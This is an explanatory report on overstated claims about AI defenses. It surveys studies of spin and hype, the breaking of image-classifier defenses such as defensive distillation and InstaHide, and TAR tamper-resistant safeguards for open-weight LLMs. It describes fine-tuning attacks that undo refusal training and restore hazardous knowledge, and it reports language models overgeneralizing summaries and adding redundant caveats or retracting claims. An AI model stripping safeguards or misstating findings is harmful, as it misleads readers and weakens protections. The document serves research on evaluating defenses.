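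*Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covered 152 studies of clinical prediction models built with machine learning, published in 2018 and 2019. In 21 abstracts, researchers recommended using their model in daily practice, and 20 of those models had no external validation. In the main text of 74 out of 133 studies, researchers recommended clinical use without external validation. Reviewers can count these cases because the field agrees that a model needs external validation. Adaptive attacks could be the equivalent test for AI defenses, since almost anyone could check whether researchers had tried one, though not how strong it was.

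Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 studies of cancer models. They searched for words such as "excellent", "novel" and "perfect" and read the context to see whether the evidence justified them. In 35 studies (56%), at least one word was too strong. In 15 (24%, though the review's abstract gives 27%), the results didn't match the analyses described in the methods section, usually because the researchers had added analyses. None of the studies had an available protocol, so readers couldn't check what the researchers had originally planned to measure.

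### Bolder abstracts in machine learning

The simplest way to measure hype is to count sensational terms. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) used an existing list to count them in abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, an increase of about 50%. It rose more slowly in arXiv papers from other fields. But a word count doesn't show whether the evidence supports the words, and machine learning also produced stronger results over those years.

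Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to measure a paper's style separately from its content. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2017 to 2025 and extracted the methods and results. A language model used these to write 30 new abstracts for each paper, in styles that ranged from cautious to visionary. GPT-4o then compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one with the stronger claims. If it picks the original in most comparisons, the original is bold for the results it describes.

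The researchers converted wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. If two abstracts have scores *a* and *b*, then

P(the judge picks the first) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

An abstract that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning a comparison between the two. People with computer science degrees repeated 69 of the comparisons, and their majority vote matched GPT-4o's choice in 88% of them.

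Average scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Peer reviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with these scores. But among papers with similar ratings, in the same subfield and year, each extra point for boldness in the abstract was associated with about three more mentions in news outlets and blogs and about 25 more citations. This differs from the findings on medical press releases, in which exaggeration brought little or no extra coverage. The study is observational, though, and well-known laboratories might both write more boldly and attract more reporters.

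Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the recent rise to AI writing tools. They estimate that AI wrote 21% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts from 2024 and 2025, compared with 9% in the most cautious tenth. The estimate was near zero for both bold and cautious older abstracts, so the detection method was not just mistaking bold writing for AI writing. Authors who want to promote their work may also be quicker to use these tools, which would explain part of the difference.

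One common boast is easier to check. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of abstracts with the phrase "state-of-the-art" often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Some of these may not be boasts, since a paper that breaks "state-of-the-art defenses" also contains the phrase. Oh then took public results from ten benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks, and compared the top 20 models on each in pairs. The model with the better average had to pass three tests:

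- its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks;
- it wins on more than 60% of the tasks;
- nobody can reverse the ranking by removing 20% of the tasks or fewer.

In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one test. A leader can even fail all three. For example, if model A scores one point lower than model B on nine tasks and 15 points higher on the tenth, A leads by 0.6 points on average. But the lead is only about 0.12 standard deviations, A wins on 10% of the tasks, and removing the tenth task puts B ahead.

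Oh's result shows that an average can guarantee little, even before an attacker picks the one attack that works. It doesn't show that half of the claims in the abstracts are unfounded, because Oh tested leaderboards and not those claims.

### Preprints in the news

Many papers on AI defenses reach reporters before peer review. The best evidence on whether reporters mention that a paper is unreviewed comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Fleerackers, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2021) examined news about 100 preprints posted in the first four months of 2020. The sample had more than 450 stories (Medical Xpress, 2021). The researchers looked for signs that the findings were uncertain, such as the words "preprint", "unreviewed" or "preliminary". More than 40% of the stories had none, and most of the others had only one, according to a University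 of Washington summary of the paper (2021). Newsrooms were working in an emergency, so the rate may differ in normal times.

Journalists became more wary of preprints after the pandemic, though perhaps not of those about AI. *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) tracked 92 English-language outlets from 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, the outlets mentioned 68% fewer preprints than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. The exception was arXiv, which most AI researchers use. Its estimated decline was zero, but the standard error was 24 percentage points, so the study could have missed a considerable drop. The study counted mentions and did not check whether the stories identified the papers as preprints.

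Labeling a paper as a preprint may not help readers much. Ratcliff et al. (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, gave people different versions of a news article about a vaccine study. Calling the study a preprint made no difference, and many readers had little idea what the word meant. But when the article hedged the findings themselves, readers had less favorable attitudes to the vaccine and trusted the scientists and the reporting less. For a robustness claim, readers would probably learn more from "the researchers tried only known attacks" than from "this paper has not been peer reviewed".

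*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* by Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) is the most relevant count of changes between papers and news because it includes computer science. It covers about 800 pairs, 168 of them from computer science. Each pair matches a finding from a paper with a sentence about it from a news story or a tweet. People with a degree in the relevant or a related field judged how each finding had changed.

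| Change from paper to news story or tweet | Computer science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| More certain | 43.5% | 29.1% |
| More general | 42.9% | 50.2% |
| More specific | 30.4% | 25.6% |
| More sensational | 39.9% | 40.1% |

These rates are probably too high for science news as a whole. The researchers left out pairs with almost identical wording, so the sample contains few faithful copies. The judges also often disagreed, and for computer science, kappa was only 0.15 for certainty and 0.17 for generality. Inconsistent judging creates apparent changes in both directions, so the difference between the two directions is more informative than either figure alone. In computer science, 43% of the reported findings were more general than the original and 30% were more specific, a modest tilt toward overgeneralization. The judges saw only single sentences,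 so a caveat in the next sentence of the story didn't count.

None of these studies counted robustness claims in security news. Individual cases can't replace such a count, especially if someone chose them because the coverage looked interesting.

### How software detects exaggeration

Coding thousands of papers and news stories by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used data from the Cardiff studies to build a detector. A language model trained on human-rated sentences places the main conclusion of an abstract and the matching sentence from the press release on a four-step version of the Cardiff ladder, with direct causation at the top. The detector then labels the pair "exaggerated", "downplayed" or "same", depending on whether the press release ranks higher than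 the abstract, lower or equal.

The researchers had 663 pairs of sentences, of which 144 were exaggerated, 113 downplayed and 406 the same. A detector that always answered "same" would be right 61% of the time and useless. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the detector's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

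Macro-F1 is the average of this score over the three labels, so each label counts equally, however rare it is. The detector that always answers "same" gets about 25 out of 100. Wright and Augenstein's best version got 61, after training on 4,500 rated sentences and 100 labeled pairs. Its precision was 60% and its recall 63%, averaged over the labels. It could help estimate a trend over many articles, but it is too unreliable to justify accusing a particular press officer of exaggerating.

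The detector would do worse on security news because it had the most trouble with claims of direct causation, and nearly every robustness claim is one. "The filter reduces jailbreaks" and "the filter prevents jailbreaks" both claim direct causation, the top step of the scale, so even a perfect version of the detector would label them "same". To detect the difference, someone would have to make a new scale for security verbs and rate thousands of examples.

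Wührl and colleagues trained detectors for other kinds of change and got similar results. In their results table, the best macro-F1 scores are 57 for causal claims, 59 for certainty and 47 for generality, although their introduction gives 57 for generality. Language models they prompted without further training did worse, but these were small open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024, and current models might do much better.

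A newer approach compares a paper's claims with its own evidence, which could catch overstatement before a press officer sees the paper. For *RIGOURATE* (2026), James, Xiao and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight language models searched each paper for evidence and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). To check the scores, two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims. Agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, adjusts for chance agreement. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

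The models also scored each claim again after reading a peer review of the paper. A reviewer of a defense paper may point out that the authors skipped an important attack, which a model could easily miss if it compared the claims only with the reported results. Reading the reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, but that average covers all kinds of machine-learning papers, and the effect might be larger for papers on defenses.

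Another recent experiment shows why human checks are necessary. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a language model judge claims from computer science papers against a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two PhD students checked 40 of the model's verdicts. The students agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" verdicts and none of the 12 "overstated" verdicts. The RIGOURATE models could search the whole paper, which should make their verdicts more accurate, but anyone using a language model to count overstatement still needs to test it on the kind of paper being studied.

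### Machine summaries

A summary can exaggerate without using strong words. If a paper says that a filter "stopped 95% of the attacks we tried" and the summary says it "stops 95% of attacks", the number is correct but the claim now covers attacks that nobody tested. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites the study's finding that the machine summaries were five times more likely than human ones to contain overgeneralizations.

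Those models are now well out of date, and the 2026 studies test related tasks instead of repeating the experiment. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared a language model's judgments of how strong a paper's main result was when it was given different sections. In some fields, the model usually judged the result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, a tool that can read only abstracts will overstate results even if it summarizes the abstracts perfectly.

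*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether published papers have already answered a research question. The models often overstated how close a paper came. In one set of questions, 34 of their 43 claims of a near match were wrong. But they caught most of these errors when asked to check each paper separately, with the full text if it was available. In another set, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims this way, and on simpler questions they kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A second check against the paper might improve summaries too, though the study did not test this.

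The newest models can also understate claims. Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to "hold up under peer review". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra retracted at least one of the authors' claims in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyzed results. When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported caveats. The same model may therefore write more or less cautiously depending on the request, so applying one error rate to all machine writing is risky.

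Two PhD students compared Astra's revisions with the full papers. Both considered 18 of the changes retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also checked 60 caveats added by three models and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Yet when the researchers deleted only the caveats, two AI reviewers gave the paragraphs lower scores. If conferences rely on such reviewers, authors will have a reason to keep redundant caveats. A reporter may then have to read through several of these to find an important caveat, such as the lack of an adaptive attack.

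## Image-classifier defenses and InstaHide, 2016 to 2021

Researchers learned to ask for adaptive attacks by watching published defenses fail. Most of those defenses protected image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. From 2016 on, a small group of critics tested these defenses and broke most of them. Nicholas Carlini, first at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at Google, took part in nearly all of this work.

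### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photo of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon with high confidence.

Researchers have to define a "slight" change, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the whole picture. The three main measures are the number of pixels changed, the overall size of the change, and the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers then set a limit, such as 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, and count how often an attacker can succeed within it. Some papers instead report accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the classifier still gets right.

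An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by computing a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the classifier's output. This is easiest for a "white-box" attacker, who has full access to the model and the defense.

### Defensive distillation and its 0.5%

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that changes only how a network is trained. A first network learns from ordinary labels, such as "7", and then relabels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network of the same size learns from these softer labels. The researchers expected the second network to react less to small changes in the image.

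Both networks train with a setting called the temperature, *T*. A classifier gives each label *i* a score *zᵢ* and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(label *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

At the usual temperature of 1, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 100, the same scores give 50.5% and 49.5%, so the network has to learn scores about 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities as before. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1 but the scores stay large, so the network gives its top answer a probability very close to 100%.

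According to the abstract, the defense can cut the success of attacks "from 95% to less than 0.5% on a studied DNN" (deep neural network), which matches the results. The researchers took 100 images of handwritten digits and tried to make the network read each one as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 112 pixels per image. They succeeded in 95.89% of the 900 attempts without the defense and in 0.45%, or about four, with it.

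The results were weaker on a second network, which sorted small color photographs. The attack success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%, though the paper's conclusion describes this as "smaller than 5%". These rates are for a temperature of 100. At 20, which the researchers suggested as a good compromise for the digits, the rates were 1.34% for the digits and about 18% for the photographs.

All these figures come from a single attack, which Papernot and colleagues had designed earlier and did not adapt to the defense. In their discussion, they acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but they doubted that knowing about the defense would help an attacker, writing that it was "not clear how he could exploit this".

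Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, on May 24, 2016. Carlini and Wagner had broken it by July, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). A slightly modified version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, but Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to the defended network.

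The defense had stopped the original attack without fixing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the network has learned scores of 200 and 0 for two labels. At a temperature of 1, the second label gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that looks for the pixel with the most influence on that probability finds none, even if a slightly altered image would fool the network. The original abstract had presented a symptom of this problem, a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients that attackers use, as an explanation for the defense's success.

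Also in July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense cut a second known attack's success rate from 88% to less than 1.5%. They didn't mention the break, which may have been too recent. Their result was probably correct, but by then it was weak evidence that the defense was secure.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at the same IEEE conference in 2017, Carlini and Wagner introduced three stronger attacks, one for each measure of change. All three succeeded on 100% of images, with or without the defense. Raising the temperature did not change how much they had to alter a digit. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added "almost no value". Their tables are slightly more favorable, since the average overall change an attacker needed on the color photographs was nearly twice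 as large with the defense (0.60 against 0.33).

### How the claim and its failure spread

Carlini and Wagner described the original claim more broadly than Papernot and colleagues had. They wrote in their abstract that the defense can take "an arbitrary neural network" and reduce the success of "current attacks" from 95% to 0.5%. The plural "attacks" had some basis, because the older attacks all failed in Carlini and Wagner's own tests too. But the 0.5% came from one attack on one network, and their abstract omits both that condition and the weaker second result. Four years later, Narayanan (2020) repeated the broad version in *Research Summary*, a piece for general readers on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website. Critics have little reason to flatter a defense, but refuting a stronger claim is more impressive.

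Other writers described distillation's success with more confidence than its failure. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of the field, says distillation was "shown" to improve resilience, but that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful". Both findings came from experiments, and Carlini and Wagner had published their code. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) still calls distillation a "powerful method", then presents Carlini and Wagner's result as something they "claimed".

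Papernot, the defense's lead author, was quicker to accept the problem. On February 15, 2017, he and Goodfellow wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that distillation "accidentally" performs gradient masking, which means it hides the gradient information an attacker would use but leaves the model's weak points in place. They added that no one had yet designed a defense that resisted a wide variety of attacks.

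OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow, Papernot and four colleagues, appeared nine days later. It lists distillation as one of only two methods that "have provided a significant defense", but warns a few lines later that attackers with more computing power can easily break both. Someone who read only the list would overestimate both defenses. Greater computing power also doesn't explain the first break of distillation, in which Carlini and Wagner's modified attack searched far more efficiently than the original.

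Neither the defense nor its failure seems to have received much news coverage, so the claim spread mainly through papers and blogs. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, a long feature on adversarial examples, doesn't mention distillation. It covers another defense, retraining the classifier on altered images, and reports that this made attacks more than 90% less effective. It also quotes Alex Kantchelian, a Berkeley researcher outside the team behind that result, who warned about future attackers and thought it "a little dangerous to say we solved all the problems" by retraining. A later story carried by Zeus News was similarly cautious and suggested that protecting computer vision may require "a more radical rethink of machine-learning technology".

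### Nine defenses from one conference

Estimating how often defenses fail requires testing more than one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting altered images and broke all ten with white-box attacks. Many of the methods also missed attacks by someone who didn't know which detector was in use.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, who have access to the model, except for two with mathematical proofs. They also left out one defense that claimed protection only against attackers without that access. Seven of the remaining nine relied on "obfuscated gradients", a form of gradient masking that follows from the defense's design. Athalye and colleagues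 broke six of these completely and one partially.

The abstract makes this distinction, but the phrase in the conclusion is "circumventing seven of nine accepted defenses". A reporter could therefore cite the same paper for a failure rate of either 67% or 78%. Anyone who wanted a rate for all twelve accepted defenses would have to add three that the study did not test.

The two defenses that survived were not especially strong. Athalye and colleagues counted a defense as broken if they could push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. The first, a form of adversarial training (training on altered images), classified 47% of attacked photographs correctly. The second managed only about 15%, even with a stricter limit on how much the attack could change each image. It survived because its designers had tested it properly and claimed little.

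Thermometer encoding is a defense that converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, which makes gradients hard to compute. Combined with adversarial training, it was reported to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The weaker original test had hidden the fact that adding the encoding made the model less robust. Their summary table lists 0% because it covers the encoding without adversarial training, as its footnote explains.

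In the original thermometer paper, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use examples made on another model, so the white-box attack should never do worse. When it does, the researchers have probably not attacked hard enough. A careful reporter could spot this warning sign in a results table without running any code.

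Athalye and colleagues also found papers that dismissed stronger attacks without trying them. One team had called such an attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack that defense and reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive tests

Designers of defenses responded by running adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses from three major machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, although almost all the defenses had already been through an adaptive test. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

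Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of similar defenses would fail. If the thirteen had been a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 79% would. They did report on every defense they had initially selected, which rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking. They mainly criticized the tests and did not call the underlying ideas worthless.

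The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense and called it adaptive, without adapting it to their own defense. Some of their attacks were also needlessly complicated. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques. The skill lay in working out which parts of a defense mattered and targeting them, which is why Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

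One of the thirteen defenses was designed to mask gradients, even though the 2018 survey had shown that this approach could fail badly. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense and offered to share code or adversarial examples. One team didn't reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Researchers can describe an adaptive test honestly and still report a success rate near zero because the attackers weren't good enough. The phrase "adaptive attack" is therefore weak evidence on its own, a problem that returned when researchers began defending language models. A better check, which Carlini and Wagner suggested in 2016, is for a defense's designers to find out why an attack failed. If they can't explain the failure, a small change to the attack may make it succeed, as it did with distillation.

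### InstaHide and the Bell Labs Prize

InstaHide was meant to protect privacy, for example for hospitals that might want to train a model together without showing each other their patients' scans. An attack on it succeeds when it recovers a recognizable private image from the scrambled versions used for training.

Huang, Song and colleagues at Princeton University described the method in *InstaHide* (2020). In their main example, it blends two private images with two images from a large public collection, then randomly flips the signs of pixel values. The result looks like noise to a person, but a neural network can still learn from it.

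The researchers called this "encryption", a word that readers may associate with mathematical guarantees. InstaHide had no such guarantee, and the paper described its security level as "conjectured". The researchers believed that recovering significant information from a four-image blend would take on the order of *N*² steps for a public collection of *N* images, or about a trillion steps for a million images. They based this on intuition from a related mathematical problem and did not prove it.

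Later in 2020, Carlini and colleagues published an attack that recovered nearly identical copies of private images, and proved that methods of this kind cannot satisfy a stricter definition of privacy. Nokia's Bell Labs still awarded InstaHide second place in its annual prize that year. Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* reports that the award was worth $50,000 and that the competition drew 208 proposals from 26 countries. It describes InstaHide as a proposal for overcoming "what seemed like a fundamental tradeoff between privacy and learning", which is much more optimistic than "conjectured".

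Carlini (2020) called the decision to give InstaHide the award "a grave error" in a December 5 blog post, *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*. Carlini was one of the attackers and so had a stake in the argument, but the attack was public and anyone could examine it. A prize may also reward a promising direction, and the competition was looking for "disruptive innovations". Still, a hospital that heard only about the prize could easily have taken it as evidence that InstaHide kept patient data safe.

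In their presentation for Bell Labs, the Princeton team acknowledged that Carlini and colleagues' attack raised some doubts, and they discussed its lessons in a blog post. They also set up a public contest, which Huang and colleagues, in *InstaHide Challenge*, describe as a way to investigate the method's security. The contest's leaderboard includes Carlini and colleagues' attack and has columns for how closely the recovered images match the originals and how long the attack takes. Running time matters for the threat model because an attack that needs too much computing time may not worry every user, although an attacker seeking medical images may be willing to use a lot of it.

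Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that altering the images in routine ways before scrambling them easily defeated Carlini and colleagues' attack. They then developed a new attack that broke this repaired version too. If they had stopped after the first result, they could have published an accurate paper about a successful defense.

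Some news coverage reported both the praise for InstaHide and its failure. *A Privacy Threat Revealed*, an item in an AI newsletter, used two short sentences to correct the impression left by the prize. It reported that InstaHide had recently "won acclaim" and then that "Researchers cracked it in short order".

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and others had tried to prevent such failures with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples. It includes a checklist of common mistakes, which they planned to update. According to the checklist, researchers should state a precise threat model, use adaptive attacks, try several different kinds of attack and report accuracy on unaltered images. They should also show how the success rate changes as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and check that adaptive attacks do better than cruder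 ones, which would have revealed the problem with thermometer encoding.

The paper warned that the items on its list were "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defense could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defenses did not. It added that using the list blindly would probably do more harm than good.

A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) added answers to the checklist, and these illustrate the worry that a paper can answer an item without settling it. Under "State a precise threat model", the researchers list features that their defense lacks, such as a detector, but do not specify what the attacker knows or can do. Under "Adaptive attacks", they name three attacks, but two are standard methods and only the third was designed for their model. Readers still have to work out the threat model and judge whether the one tailored attack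 was any good.

Five of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke come from papers published in 2020, after the checklist was available. Five is too few to measure the checklist's effect, and nothing shows how those defenses would have been tested without it. But inadequate tests still reached the leading conferences despite published advice and peer review.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack instead, a ready-made package of four attacks with fixed settings. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist's advice helped make it a popular benchmark. AutoAttack is much better than a static list of altered images because it computes new ones for each model and checks that its searches have finished. It also makes results easier to compare, which suits the 2026 paper, where researchers use it to measure several models in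 the same way. But nobody redesigns the four attacks for each new defense, so a good AutoAttack score can't replace the adaptive test that the checklist called for.

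## Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) and the WIRED story

The attackers in the image-classifier studies could change only the model's inputs. Attackers can also change the model itself if it is open-weight, like those in Meta's Llama series. Anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts of their choice. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, can undo that training. The developer can't filter the requests or suspend the account, because the copy runs on someone else's computer.

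Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a defense called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The preprint appeared on August 1, 2024, and the technology magazine WIRED covered it the next day.

### How TAR works

The researchers worked with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their main goal was to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and to make that knowledge hard to restore.

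The researchers first damaged the model's knowledge of the hazardous subject. They trained it so that its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, resembled random noise whenever it read hazardous text, while it still predicted ordinary text well. Other methods of removing knowledge do something similar, and fine-tuning usually reverses their effects.

TAR's main contribution is a further round of training against simulated attackers. The researchers' software repeats these steps 750 times:

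1. It attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. It measures how certain the attacked copy is about the next word in other hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would leave the copy less certain.
4. It also adjusts the original model to stay good at ordinary text.

In symbols, if θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the software looks for the θ that minimizes

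λ₁ × average of *L*ₜ(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*ᵣ(θ).

The average covers the simulated attacks. *L*ₜ is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text, and *L*ᵣ is low when the original model handles ordinary text much as it did before. The two λ values weight these two terms. In the first version, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1, giving resistance to tampering more weight than ordinary ability.

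Step 3 is difficult because every change to the original model alters all 64 steps of the attack that follows. Calculating those effects exactly would take too much computing power for a model of this size. The researchers instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, work out which correction would help the attacked copy, and apply it to the original.

The TAR researchers trained the model to make the attacker's copy uncertain because a more obvious goal, making the copy as wrong as possible, had failed. Under that goal, the copy's errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. Training for uncertainty kept the errors high throughout.

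In a talk dated October 23, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) described TAR as adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. Mazeika, one of the TAR paper's two senior authors, said it was inspired by earlier work by Peter Henderson and colleagues on an older type of language model.

### What WMDP measures

To check whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions ask for expert knowledge related to dangerous information rather than for the information itself, on the theory that a model without the related knowledge would lack the dangerous knowledge too.

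Before anyone applied TAR, Llama 3 scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, 47.8% on chemical security and 46.4% on cybersecurity. Since guessing already earns 25%, the share of the lost biosecurity performance that an attack restores is

(score after the attack − 25%) / (70.5% − 25%).

An attack that brings the score to 60% has therefore restored 77% of what the model lost.

A score near 25% is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but fail to show it in this kind of test, and the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

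### The August 2024 claim

In the August abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They concluded that "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem".

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives good evidence that TAR was better than earlier methods. After 28 different attacks, mostly of 1,000 steps but some of 5,000, the TAR model's biosecurity score averaged 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for the four other methods in the main comparison. Without the training against simulated attackers, TAR averaged 59.4%, no better than those methods.

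The researchers' own results showed that "cannot" was too strong, though. In the analysis section, they reported that TAR was "currently not robust" to two of the 28 attacks, both of which used a common variant of fine-tuning. They expected that future work could easily fix this. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions the failure. An appendix also includes the general caveat that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented".

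The average made the failure less visible. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is (26 × 25% + 2 × 70%) / 28, or about 28%, which looks like a nearly perfect defense. But an attacker who downloads the model can choose one of the two attacks that work.

The word "safeguards" also covered two quite different results. Besides removing knowledge, the researchers used TAR to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time against the version trained to protect refusals, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3.

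TAR's threat model was clearer than GAVEL's. The attacker has full access to the weights and reasonable computing power, for example enough for 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The researchers excluded attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. They did not test the wide range of attackers with budgets between 5,000 steps and that limit.

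### How "steps" became "attempts"

Knight (2024) reported the result for WIRED on August 2 in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*. According to the story, the model withstood "thousands of attempts" to retrain it, whereas the abstract's phrase was "thousands of steps".

An attempt is a complete attack, from downloading the model to checking whether the knowledge has come back. A step is one small update to the model during that attack. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for 1,000 steps and fails has made one attempt. Tamirisa and colleagues tested 28 kinds of attack, and at least two worked.

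A single failed attack of 3,000 steps gives little idea of what would happen if someone ran it again. If 3,000 independent attempts had all failed, that would be strong evidence that TAR could hold off an attacker who keeps trying.

"Attempts" is an easy mistake to make, because few WIRED readers would know what a fine-tuning step is, so the term needs some translation. "Thousands of small training updates" would have been accurate and nearly as short. Medicine's usual checks for spin could all miss this change, because the number is the same, the verb is no stronger, and the person checking would have to know how fine-tuning works to notice that the unit is different.

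In other respects the story was more careful than the abstract. The headline uses "could" where the abstract uses "cannot", and Knight reported that the method was not perfect. Knight also quoted a critic, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who thought developers should deal with the training data instead of the finished model. EleutherAI later helped test that approach, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*.

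Knight also asked for the opinion of Henderson, whose earlier method had inspired TAR. Henderson praised the new work, and four months later co-wrote the most detailed critique of it.

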